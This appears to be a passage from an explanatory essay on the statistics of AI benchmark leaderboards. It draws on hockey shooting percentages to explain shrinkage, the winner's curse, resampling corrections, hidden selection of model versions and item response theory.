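Kierans used the beta-binomial model to predict the shooting percentages of NHL forwards in 2019–20 from their previous three seasons. The prior was a beta distribution with $\alpha = 12.96$ and $\beta = 149.22$, fitted to forwards with at least 200 shots. This is the same as adding 162 shots, 13 of them goals, to every player's record.

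The thesis counts every attempt as a shot, including those that miss the net or that a defender blocks. Its prior therefore averages only 8.0%, although forwards score on roughly 10% of their shots on goal. Applying this prior to shots on goal would pull every forward towards an average about two percentage points too low. Because blocked attempts count, the estimates of shooting skill also include a player's ability to get the puck past defenders.

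The shrunken estimates explained 12.1% of the variance in the forwards' 2019–20 percentages ($R^2 = 0.121$), compared with 9.8% for the raw percentages. For defensemen, the figure rose from 6.1% to 8.1%. These gains look small partly because the test could show only some of the benefit of shrinking. Kierans turned the raw percentages into predictions using a regression line with a slope of 0.345, which had already shrunk every forward by about two-thirds. The improvement from 0.098 to 0.121 comes only from shrinking players with few attempts more than players with many. The 2019–20 percentages also contain luck, so no method could have come close to an $R^2$ of 1. If $M$ is 300 attempts and a forward takes 200 in a season, even the true scores would explain only 40% of the variance.

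Kierans also compared two forwards with very different amounts of data. William Nylander had 48 goals on 747 attempts (6.4%) and Brady Tkachuk had 22 on 275 (8.0%). Shrinkage raises Nylander's estimate to 6.7% and leaves Tkachuk's at 8.0%, because he was already at the average. Kierans drew a million random values from each player's updated distribution, and Tkachuk's was higher 79.9% of the time. That probability is more useful to a general manager choosing between them than two percentages and a warning about small samples.

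However, Kierans fitted the prior to observed percentages, which include luck, so it is too wide and shrinks scores too little. Suppose every forward had a true score of exactly 8% and took 400 attempts. The observed percentages would still have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and a beta distribution fitted to them would have an $M$ of about 400. Using that distribution as the prior would move each player's score only halfway to the average, when it should move all the way.

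If everyone has about $n$ attempts, the fitted value and the true one are related by

$$\frac{1}{M_\text{fitted}} \approx \frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{n}$$

With a fitted value of 162, the true $M$ would be about 240 at around 500 attempts per forward, and about 270 at 400 attempts. With an $M$ of 240, the probability in the comparison between Nylander and Tkachuk is still about 80%, because stronger shrinkage reduces both the gap and the uncertainty. The larger $M$ matters more for extreme records. A forward with 30 goals on 200 attempts would get an estimate of 11.2% with an $M$ of 240, instead of 11.9% with 162.

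The fix is to fit the prior to the counts of goals and attempts instead of the percentages. Under the beta-binomial model, the probability of $k$ goals on $n$ attempts for a player drawn at random from the group is

$$\binom{n}{k}\frac{B(\alpha+k,\ \beta+n-k)}{B(\alpha,\ \beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta distribution's total probability 1. The analyst multiplies these probabilities over all players and picks the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the product largest. The formula already allows for the luck expected in $n$ attempts, so only the remaining variation widens the prior. It also removes the need for a 200-attempt minimum, since a player with 15 attempts has little influence on the fit. (Arctic Ice Hockey's estimate of about 3,100 shots had the opposite flaw, a prior that was too narrow.)

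### Shrinking benchmark scores

If all models take tests of the same length and share one group average, shrinkage narrows the gaps between their scores but can't change their order, because every score keeps the same fraction of its distance from the average. For the twenty closely matched models described earlier, a 30-item test has a reliability of 0.05, so shrinkage would reduce a 32-point spread on the leaderboard to less than two points. The models' true range is seven or eight points, so the shrunken scores understate how much the models differ, even though each is the best available guess for its model.

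Moving scores towards the average can change the order of the models when their tests differ in length. Suppose the group average is 75%, $M$ is 20, and all the items come from the same pool. A model with 27 correct out of 30 has a raw score of 90% and an estimate of 42/50, or 84.0%. A model with 420 correct out of 500 has a raw score of 84% and an estimate of 435/520, or 83.7%, so the first model's lead shrinks from six points to about 0.3. With 26 correct answers instead of 27, the first model would still have the higher raw score, at 86.7%, but its estimate of 82.0% would be lower than the second model's.

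Moving scores towards different group averages can also reverse the order of two models, even on the same test. Suppose small models average 60% and large ones 80%, with an $M$ of 20 in both groups. A small model with 24 out of 30 gets an estimate of 72%, and a large model with 22 out of 30 gets 76%. This is a reasonable forecast of how the two would do on new items, but it would be hard to defend as a published ranking to the small model's developer, whose model solved more of the problems and ranked lower because of how other small models had done.

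Shrinkage is harder to apply to leaderboards that rank models by head-to-head votes instead of marked answers. Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2018), in *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage*, explain the difficulty using American football. Teams mostly play others in their own conference, so a season's results can rank two teams from the same conference fairly well but are little help in comparing two from different conferences. The uncertainty is in the comparison between two teams and varies from pair to pair, so the amount of shrinkage has to depend on who has played whom. Their shrunken ratings predicted results better than unshrunken ones in online surveys and several sports.

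### Hierarchical models of AI scores

A hierarchical model generalises this idea. It arranges results in levels, such as items within tasks and tasks within subjects, and estimates the averages and spreads at all levels together. Each score then moves towards the average of its own group. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) used one to compare pairs of classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) over many data sets. They report that this gave lower estimation error than averaging each data set's results separately.

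The UK AI Security Institute has released software for applying these methods to AI evaluations. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend it especially for tests with fewer than 20 data points, where they expect conventional methods to fail. In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, and the hierarchical model estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. With that much data, shrinkage barely changes either estimate.

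The bigger difference is in the overall score. Pooling all the items gives about 78%, because most of them are reasoning items, while the hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two subjects. Averaging the two subject scores would give a similar result. Ordinary 95% intervals from the same counts would run from about 44% to 50% and from 83% to 85%, nearly the same as the Bayesian intervals. Luettgau and colleagues warn that conventional standard errors look misleadingly narrow beside the Bayesian intervals, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval.

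The prior would matter much more on a small test. Under the prior in this example, subjects typically differ from their common average by only about 0.1 logits, but coding and reasoning turned out to be about 1.8 logits apart. Thousands of answers can outweigh such a prior, but with 20 items per subject, it would move each score about 95% of the way to the common average.

Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is also risky with little data. It applies when the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. The models that scored 27 out of 30 and 420 out of 500 meet this condition, yet the first could easily be eight points better or ten points worse than the second. The first model's interval contains the second's mainly because a score on only 30 items is so imprecise.

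*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) uses the beta-binomial model to pool one AI model's results over several tasks. The estimate for a task with few items then also uses the model's results on other tasks. In the paper's worked example, models A and B both have a true accuracy of 50% on two large tasks, but B is better on a task with only 200 items, where its true accuracy is 52.5%. On that task, A answers 100 items correctly and B answers 115. A conventional 95% interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero, but the Bayesian interval excludes it, correctly indicating that B is better.

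But the example gives each model its own prior, worth about 4,000 imaginary answers per task, with an average of 50% for A and 52.5% for B, so the priors already favour the right model. Even if B had matched A on every task, with 100 of the 200 correct, the Bayesian interval would have put B ahead by roughly 0.3 to 2 points. The example shows how strong a prior can be, but it isn't evidence that shrinkage improves accuracy.

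Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. They gave two small language models four sets of prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, with 25 attempts at each prompt. Their statistical model groups prompts with similar meanings and assumes the same success rate within each group. Grouping reduced the average absolute error of their predictions on held-back prompts by between 4% and 73%. The reduction was largest where many prompts were near-copies of one another. However, the method borrows information between similar prompts, so the result is only indirect evidence about borrowing between different AI models.

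*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and reports that hierarchical models gave less biased estimates on question-answering benchmarks. On a benchmark for AI agents, their estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the next-best method, which resamples whole groups of items. Stability alone doesn't show that estimates are accurate, since a method that ignored the data and always returned the prior would be perfectly stable.

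Bayesian scoring can also have advantages unrelated to shrinkage. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) applies it to repeated runs on the AIME and similar contests, and finds steadier rankings than with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. But if every item has the same prior and every model gets the same number of runs, the Bayesian score ranks models the same way as their average accuracy. The steadier rankings must then come from averaging all the runs, which doesn't require a prior.

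These methods are still uncommon in AI evaluation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), for example, introduces a software package that uses conventional statistics, though it acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favor of Bayesian methods. The main problem it raises is that most evaluations report no uncertainty at all.

### When a new model is a real advance

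The main objection to shrinking AI scores is that a new model may be much better than the models in its reference group. Suppose older models average 60% with an $M$ of 30, and a new one gets 28 out of 30, or 93.3%. The shrunken estimate is 76.7%. If the new model's true score is 92%, shrinkage increases the error from about 1 percentage point to about 15.

The formula assumes that, before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect more from this model than from any other in the group. That is roughly fair for a forward in an established league, but developers release a new model because they think it is better. The assumption matters most on short tests, where the formula changes scores more. On a 500-item test, the same prior would lower a score of 93% (465 correct) to only 91.1%.

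One reply is to choose a better reference group. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows how to shrink scores towards a trend line instead of a flat average. Its example is a kidney function score that declines with age, measured in 157 healthy volunteers. The only 55-year-old scored −0.01, while the line predicted −1.46 for that age. Combining the two with the James–Stein formula gives about −0.45. An analyst could do the same for AI models, using release date or size instead of age. If the trend predicts 80% for a model released now, and models stay close enough to the trend that $M$ is 60, then 28 out of 30 becomes 84.4%. The student paper on goalies suggests another reference group, the player's own past. Two goalies with the same save percentage this month should get different forecasts if one has had a much better career. An analyst could use the scores of a model's predecessors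 in a similar way.

Luettgau and colleagues likewise suggest basing priors on earlier models from the same family or developer. They accept that the choice is subjective, but argue that a stated prior is at least open to criticism. The analyst still has a lot of freedom in choosing the prior, since the same score of 28 out of 30 was adjusted to 76.7% with one group and 84.4% with another. A developer's first model has no earlier models on which to base a prior, and the newest model is always at the end of the trend line, where past data would give the least sign of a sudden jump.

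Narrow groups are also small. A model family, for example, might have four or five members. Efron notes that empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the group's own results, needs many parallel problems to work well. Even with 17 other batters to learn from, allowing for uncertainty in the amount of shrinkage would make the interval for Clemente about 60% wider.

Another reply is to keep the group but change the shape of the prior. A heavy-tailed prior allows for occasional members very far from the average, so it shrinks moderate scores and leaves extreme ones nearly alone. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, developed at Meta for experiments that test product changes. Each experiment gets its own prior variance, which grows with the square of its observed effect. If the standard error and the usual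 spread of effects are both 1, ordinary shrinkage turns an observed effect of 2 into 1.0 and an effect of 10 into 5.0. The hybrid method turns them into 1.1 and 9.6.

Meta had repeated 167 of these experiments on new samples, so Mudd and colleagues could check the estimates. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average absolute error by 12%, and the hybrid method by 21%. In simulations where the true effects had very heavy tails, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no shrinkage, which supports the objection. These were product experiments with typically tiny effects, so the same percentages may not apply to AI models.

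For the model with 28 out of 30, the choices lead to quite different estimates:

| Method | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| No shrinkage | 93.3% |
| Older models as the group | 76.7% |
| Older models, moving at most one standard error | About 84% |
| Older models, hybrid method | About 86% |
| Trend by release date | 84.4% |
| Older models, plus a 1 in 50 chance of a jump to 92% | About 89% |
| Older models, plus a 1 in 1,000 chance of a jump to 92% | About 79% |

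The last two rows show that a heavy tail depends on an assumption about how often new models make large jumps. A model drawn from the old group has only about a 0.15% chance of scoring exactly 28, while a model with a true score of 92% has a 27% chance, so the result favours a jump by about 185 to 1. If one new model in 50 makes such a jump, the probability that this one did is 79%. If only one in 1,000 does, it is 16%. Thirty items can't establish how common such jumps are, and a prior that lets a real advance keep most of its high score will do the same for a lucky result.

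## Why the top score is usually too high

If ten equally good models take a benchmark, the top score will almost certainly be higher than that model's true score. Each of the ten scores is right on average, but the luckiest one ends up at the top. This is called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions for oil leases, where the highest bidder was often the company that had most overestimated the oil.

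### The highest of several noisy scores

If the ten errors are independent and follow the normal curve, any one model has a 6.7% chance of scoring more than 1.5 standard errors above its true score. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is $1 - 0.933^{10}$, or 50%. The leader's score therefore has about an even chance of being more than 1.5 standard errors too high, and on average it is 1.54 standard errors too high. If all ten have a true score of 70% and the benchmark has 50 items, the standard error is 6.5 points, so the leader will typically score about 80%.

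Models that answer the same items share some of their luck, which reduces the inflation. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, each error consists of a shared part, with a fraction $\rho$ of the variance, and a part of the model's own. An easy set of items raises every score and doesn't help any model to win. Only the models' own luck does that, so the inflation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, which reduces the 10 points to about 7:

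| Equally good models | Inflation in standard errors, independent errors | 50 items, independent | 50 items, correlation 0.5 | 500 items, correlation 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.7 points | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7.5 points | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10.0 points | 7.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 12.1 points | 8.6 points | 2.7 points |
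| 50 | 2.25 | 14.6 points | 10.3 points | 3.3 points |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of models, and it nearly disappears when one model is much better than the rest, because that model doesn't need luck to win. Even in a close field, the leader is the best choice if all the models took the same test and nothing else is known about them, but its score is a poor forecast of how it will do on new items.

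### Last season's best shooters

The same effect appears in hockey from one season to the next. *Does Shooting Percentage Fluctuate In The NHL?* (Moneypuck, 2009) lists the 15 players with the highest shooting percentages in 2007–08, along with their percentages a year later. Their average fell from 18.45% to 14.03%. Mike Ribeiro, who had led the list with 25.2%, dropped to 13.5%. The top 13 all declined, and the bottom two, Ryan Malone and Daniel Briere, improved.

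If forwards average 10%, the 15 players kept about 48% of their distance from that average the following year. The reliability formula, with an $M$ of 205, predicts the same for players with about 190 shots each. The 15 players' career average was 14.46%, close to what they shot that following year.

A benchmark usually has no equivalent of hockey's next season, when players take new shots. Running the models again on the same items doesn't remove the noise that comes from the choice of items, so the leader's inflated score can stay on the leaderboard until somebody writes new ones.

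### Estimating the inflation by resampling

The table above assumes equally good models, but real leaderboards mix close rivals with weak entries. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?* ("SOTA" is short for state of the art), estimate the inflation from a leaderboard's own data. Their method requires knowing which tasks each entry solved, but not how the true scores are distributed.

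With an unlimited supply of tasks, one could build many new benchmarks, rank the entries on each, and measure how far the winners' scores exceeded their true scores. Xu and colleagues approximate this by drawing tasks at random from the existing benchmark, allowing repeats, and ranking all the entries on the drawn tasks. They then measure the winner's luck in the draw by comparing its score on those tasks with its score on the full benchmark. Scoring every entry on the same drawn tasks preserves the luck they share.

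The resamples have to be smaller than the benchmark. Two equally good entries will usually have somewhat different scores on the full benchmark by chance. A full-size resample carries that difference over as if it were real, so the lucky entry wins too many of the resamples, and the estimated inflation comes out too low. Smaller resamples are noisier, and the added noise swamps such accidental differences while leaving the large, real ones mostly intact. Xu and colleagues draw $m = N^{0.9}$ tasks, rounded down, from a benchmark of $N$, which is 268 out of 500 or 33 out of 50.

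Let $s_j$ be entry $j$'s score on the full benchmark and $s_j^{(b)}$ its score on resample $b$, and let $j_b(k)$ be the entry that finishes in position $k$ on that resample. With $B$ resamples, the correction for position $k$ is

$$\text{correction}(k) = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}} \times \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(s^{(b)}_{j_b(k)} - s_{j_b(k)}\right)$$

The correction for each position is the average amount by which the entry in that position on a smaller set of tasks beats its own full score, scaled down because the smaller set is noisier. The same correction applies whichever entry holds the position. Near the bottom of a close field, corrections tend to be negative because bad luck helped to put the entries there.

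Xu and colleagues analyzed a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. It had 173 entries, each a model with its scaffold. In resamples of 268 tasks, the winner beat its own full score by about 1.5 points on average, which scales down to 1.12 points for the full 500 tasks. Three equally good models whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would produce roughly the same inflation. The other 170 entries add little because few of them ever come close to winning. Two entries were tied for the lead at 79.2%, so Xu and colleagues averaged the corrections for first and second place, which gave 0.90 points and an adjusted score of 78.3%. The correction lowered the third entry's score from 78.8% to 78.2%, so the leaders' advantage over it shrank from 0.4 points to 0.1.

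The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of the 13 increases were smaller than 0.90 points. This comparison is rough because the 0.90 figure describes the 2026 leaderboard and the previous records were also inflated. But a paired comparison wouldn't support the new records any better. At scores near 80%, the gap between two entries on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, more than twice the median increase.

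Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks, and the corrections for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Seven were above one point. Here are seven of the benchmarks, including both extremes:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjusted | Entries in top tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
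| Tau2-Bench, retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 82.0% | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The retail and telecom parts of Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, have the same number of tasks and entries, but the retail correction is about twelve times as large. The telecom leader is well ahead of its rivals and finished first in 94% of the resamples. It also scored close to 100%, where luck affects scores less.

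### Rank intervals and tiers

The same resamples show how stable each entry's rank is. A rank interval is the range of positions an entry could plausibly take if the items were drawn again. Xu and colleagues list an entry's positions across 5,000 resamples and cut off a tenth at each end, leaving an interval that covers at least 80% of them.

The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified each have a rank interval from 1st to 6th. They finished first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third entry did so in 26.4%. The fourth entry's interval runs from 2nd to 13th, and the two entries tied for 9th have intervals from 5th to 21st. Xu and colleagues scale the scores back to 500 tasks but not these intervals, so the intervals are wider than full-size resamples would give.

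Tiers group entries whose order is unclear. Starting from the top, Xu and colleagues add entries to a tier as long as all their intervals share at least one position, then start a new tier with the next entry. If only neighbouring intervals had to overlap, a tier could include entries whose intervals share no position. The top tier of SWE-bench Verified contains 13 of the 173 entries, all of which could plausibly be 6th, and the whole leaderboard has 15 tiers. Of the 14 benchmarks, 12 have more than one entry in the top tier.

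Entries in the same tier may still differ in quality, but their results on these tasks aren't enough to rank them at the chosen level of confidence. The top tier of SWE-bench Verified has 13 entries with 80% intervals, 24 with 95% intervals, and 29 with 99% intervals.

### Testing the correction

To check the corrections, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. Each time, they ranked the entries and calculated the correction on one half, then checked the winner's score on the other half, where its luck shouldn't carry over. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. A half-length benchmark has about 1.4 times the inflation of the full one, so 2.38 overstates the problem on the real leaderboards. For positions two to five, the correction removed about half of the error.

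The results varied widely around these averages. The error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18 on SWE-bench Verified, and from 7.83 to 3.22 on LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, an error that is still large. The correction made the winner's score slightly less accurate on two benchmarks, the telecom tasks and LiveBench's pooled score. On both, the leader is well ahead and its score had little inflation to remove.

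Xu and colleagues use a simulation to show why this happens. Two models with true scores of 50% and 60% take 500 tasks. The better one nearly always wins, so the real inflation is less than 0.01 points, but the average correction is 0.18 points because some small resamples pick the wrong winner. With resamples of 41 tasks, the correction rises to 0.82 points. If the true scores are instead 50% and 50.5%, the worse model wins 43% of the time, and the correction reduces the inflation from 1.23 points to 0.22.

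The mathematical guarantee covers models that fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between the groups. For such models, the error left after the correction shrinks faster than the inflation as tasks are added. Real models are rarely exactly equal, and Xu and colleagues describe the assumption as an idealisation. When the true differences between models are about as large as the noise, the method can correct too much or too little.

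The correction also depends on the size of the resamples. For SWE-bench Verified, the correction for first place rises from 1.12 to 1.91 points as the exponent falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The default exponent gave the smallest correction on all 14 benchmarks, so the published figures are conservative.

The method also treats the tasks as independent random draws from a larger population, although SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from only 12 software projects. Allowing results on tasks from the same project to vary together left the correction almost unchanged at 1.16 points but cut the top tier from 13 entries to 4. Part of that cut probably comes from the noise level, because this check used the noise expected from 500 tasks rather than 268.

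Xu and colleagues take the recorded answers as fixed and say that the effect of generating new ones needs separate study, though this may understate what resampling the tasks covers. Random variation between runs that is independent from task to task is already part of the spread in the recorded results, so resampling the tasks captures it. Resampling can't capture anything that shifts a whole run at once, such as a biased judge.

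### Correction and shrinkage compared

Shrinkage is the other obvious remedy. With the right prior it would remove the winner's curse completely, because a shrunken estimate is the average true score of all models with that observed result, however one of them came to be selected. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues compare the two approaches on 100 simulated leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 472 tasks. The true scores are known, so the errors can be measured exactly:

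| Method | Average inflation left in the winner's score | Typical size of the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Beta-binomial shrinkage | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |
| Full-size resamples | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| Smaller resamples | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |

Shrinkage removed only about a fifth of the inflation, probably because the prior was fitted to all 173 entries, which range from very weak to very strong. In a field with a standard deviation of 20 points, $M$ is about 5, so shrinkage moves a score based on 472 tasks about 1% of the way to the average. For a leader 30 points above the average, that is 0.3 points, close to the 0.32 removed in the simulation. The prior describes the whole field well but contains little information about how close together the top scores are. A prior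 fitted to the leading group might have done much better. Xu and colleagues say that their result concerns only this version of shrinkage.

All of the methods do less well in the last column, which shows the typical error (the root mean squared error). The best of them reduces the winner's error only from 1.97 points to 1.55, and for second place, shrinkage does equally well. Removing the average inflation doesn't remove the ordinary noise in a single score, so an adjusted score of 78.3% could still easily be a point or two off.

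### Choosing the best of many versions

All of this assumes that the leaderboard shows every model that was tested. A developer who tests many versions privately and publishes the best one has already picked the highest of several noisy scores, and readers can't determine from the public scores how many versions were tested.

The best-known case comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between anonymous answers from two models. It converts the votes into ratings similar to those in chess. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models. Google had tested 10 over the three months studied, while academic laboratories had tested none. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has competing models on the leaderboard.)

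Sources disagree about how much this helps. The summary of results in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, since testing more versions can't reduce the gain. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the original simulation drew scores from a normal curve with an arbitrarily chosen width. Its own simulation found a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

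Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, since each score had a standard error of about 11 points, which makes a 17-point gap only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference. But publishing only the highest score raises the result even when the differences are noise. With that standard error, publishing the better of two identical copies would gain about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would gain about 22. LMArena's figure of 11 points gained from 50 tests implies a standard error of only about 5, presumably because those models would have more votes. The two sides' results are therefore fairly consistent.

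Different versions of a model also differ in quality, and *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, criticizes the simulation for mixing up these differences with luck. Finding a better version is a legitimate use of a benchmark. The reliability formula gives the share of the gain that is real. If the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 5 points and each measured rating has a standard error of 5, reliability is one half. The best of 27 would then score about 14 points above the average version, but only 7 of those points would be real.

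Even the part of a top score that isn't luck can mislead if the chosen version isn't the one people get. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 Maverick listed was a version customised to appeal to human voters, according to a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

Chatbot Arena's big advantage over a fixed benchmark is that new votes keep arriving and diluting the luck in the old ones, as later shots do for a hockey player. If a model starts with 3,000 votes and 11 points of inflation, another 3,000 votes cut the inflation to 5.5 points, and 9,000 more instead of 3,000 cut it to less than 3. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. If the old votes still count, more than 6 of the 11 points would remain after those 2,000 votes.

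Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), labels any model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it has "enough" fresh votes. Developers can still test several versions and receive the results privately. The policy doesn't include two changes that Singh and colleagues had asked for, which were publishing the scores of all tested versions and setting a fixed limit on versions tested, such as three at a time.

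### How many hidden versions a lead can withstand

A fixed benchmark gets no new votes, so the inflation from hidden selection never fades. Outsiders can't correct for it directly because they don't know how many versions the developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead ask how many hidden versions it would take to make a published lead unconvincing.

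The answer depends on how similar the versions are. Twenty-seven identical models that always gave the same answers would all get the same score, and picking the best would gain nothing. Suppose instead that the versions' scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other and 0.5 with a rival's score. (Yang and Chen measured an average of 0.50 between models from different developers, the same value that Wang's rule implies.) Divide each version's lead over the rival by its standard error. If no version is truly better than the rival, the probability that the best of $k$ leads by more than $z$ standard errors is at most

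$$1 - \mathrm{E}_H\left[\Phi\left(\frac{z - \sqrt{\rho}\,H}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)^k\right]$$

Here $H$ is the luck that all the leads share, which has a standard normal distribution, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $x$. Once $H$ is fixed, the leads are independent, so the chance that all $k$ stay below $z$ is the $k$th power of the chance that any one does. $\mathrm{E}_H$ averages this over the possible values of $H$.

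With a single version, a lead of 1.64 standard errors is enough at the 5% level (this is a one-sided test, which looks only for an advantage). With 27 versions, the requirement is higher:

| Correlation between versions | Lead required, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

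For two models near 80% on a 500-item benchmark, a correlation of 0.56 raises the required lead from about 2.9 points to 4.8.

The right correlation is hard to determine. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Across all the individual answers, the correlation between versions was about 0.9. But a leaderboard that averages the two benchmark scores gives GSM8K half the weight, despite it having only 9% of the questions. Because GSM8K is shorter, it contributes about 91% of the noise in the average, and the versions agreed much less on it, so the correlation between their average scores was only 0.46. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's subjects, rather than its individual questions, as randomly drawn, the correlation rose to 0.92.

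They then checked 394 comparisons on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, each between a model and the next one down from another developer. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Only three of the 394 passed the ordinary test for a single version, so for nearly all neighbours on this leaderboard, the scores couldn't separate the two models even before accounting for hidden selection.

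The top model, one of the three exceptions, led by 2.61 standard errors. If its hidden versions had a correlation of at least 0.56, that lead would remain significant with up to 17 of them, or only 8 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. For the lead to remain significant with 27, the correlation would have to be at least 0.69, or 0.85 with the same allowance. Nobody outside the developer can check this, and the figure of 27 comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, not from this leaderboard. On the leaderboard's second version, a lead of 3.01 standard errors did remain significant with 27 hidden versions at a correlation of 0.56, even with the allowance.

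These calculations assume that the developer chose the versions before seeing any benchmark results. A developer who uses each score to design the next version can fit the benchmark more and more closely, and the formula doesn't account for that. Scoring the chosen version on new items would protect against this, because neither its luck on the old items nor its fit to those particular items would carry over.

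## Adjusting for the difficulty of shots and questions

A shooting percentage counts a rebound from the edge of the crease the same as a long shot through traffic, and a benchmark score counts an easy question the same as a hard one. Hockey analysts correct for this with expected goals, and test designers use item response theory. Both methods estimate how hard each attempt was and adjust the player's or model's results for that difficulty. The correction can do more for AI tests than for hockey, but it relies on answers from earlier models and can fail badly when a new model is unlike them.

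### Expected goals

An expected goals model gives each shot a probability of going in, based on its location and context. Noel traces the idea in hockey to Alan Ryder, whose 2004 model used distance, shot type and whether the shot was a rebound. Adding up the probabilities of a player's shots gives the number of goals an average shooter would have scored on them. Subtracting that sum from the player's actual goals gives their goals above expected.

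McCurdy (2018), in *The Magnus Prediction Models*, works through a wrist shot from 30 feet, straight in front of the net. The log-odds of a goal start at −2.55, the distance subtracts 0.96, and the full view of the net adds 1.15, for a total of −2.36. The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, converts this to a probability of 8.6%. A player who took 100 such shots would have 8.6 expected goals. If the player scored 12, that would be 3.4 above expected, but the standard deviation from luck alone is 2.8 goals.

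Knowing the difficulty of the shots hardly reduces that luck. Suppose half of a player's shots have a 4% chance of going in and the other half 16%. If we treat them all as 10% shots, the variance from luck is 0.09 per shot. If we use the actual probabilities, it is 0.086, only 4% less. Even good scoring chances in hockey usually fail, so most of the uncertainty remains when we know how difficult each shot is. Adjusting for expected goals mainly removes the difference between players who shoot from good spots and players who don't.

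Benchmark questions vary much more in difficulty. A given model is nearly certain to get many of them right or wrong, and for the R1-Distill models on the AIME, the choice of questions accounted for about half of the variance in a single run. A method that adjusts for the difficulty of each question therefore has much more noise to remove.

### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from human testing. Its two-parameter version gives each item $j$ a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$, its probability of solving the item is

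$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. When $a_j$ is large, the chance rises steeply with ability around that point, and when $a_j$ is near zero, strong and weak models do about equally well. The analyst estimates $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the answers of earlier models, then finds the ability that makes a new model's answers most probable.

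Take an easy item ($b=-1$, $a=1$), a medium one ($b=0$, $a=2$) and a hard one ($b=1$, $a=0.5$). Three models each solve two of them:

| Solved | Missed | Accuracy | Estimated ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy, medium | Hard | 67% | 1.21 |
| Medium, hard | Easy | 67% | 0.50 |
| Easy, hard | Medium | 67% | −0.34 |

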